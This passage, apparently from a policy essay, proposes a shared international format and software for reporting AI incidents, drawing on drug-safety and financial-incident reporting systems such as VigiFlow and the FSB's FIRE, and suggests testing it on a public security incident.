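Money is a serious limit for a national agency. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million for 2024. Wei and Heim warn that some regulators also avoid asking for reports because a high number might make them look bad. A council of regulators could set the core while an organisation with no power to punish ran the software.

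The Uppsala Monitoring Centre plays roughly that part in drug safety. It develops and maintains VigiFlow, a system for managing case reports that around 100 national regulators were using at the start of 2025. The centre doesn't customise VigiFlow for individual countries, which can frustrate a regulator with unusual needs but keeps the records compatible. For AI, shared software might help a small country more than a place on the committee that writes the standard.

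The core is probably best maintained by a council of regulators, hosted by the OECD and advised by developers, hospitals and other deployers. Each authority would maintain its own module, and ISO could publish the result once it was stable. Recent work suggests that a first version needn't take as long as E2B's latest revision. The G7 group wrote its guidance between August 2025 and February 2026. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cyber security agency, already says that changes are expected as AI develops. FIRE took 18 months, including tests on different kinds of incident. The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) taxonomy package* (2025) reached version 1.0.1 three months after its release, and the board planned a workshop in 2027 to review banks' and authorities' experience with the format.

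A similar test for AI could start with events that are already public. Several authorities could each fill in the record for the July break-in without seeing one another's entries, some using OpenAI's account and others using Hugging Face's first notice. If their software then failed to link the two accounts, or linked them but did not preserve their disagreement over what happened, the core would need more work before any law required companies to use it.
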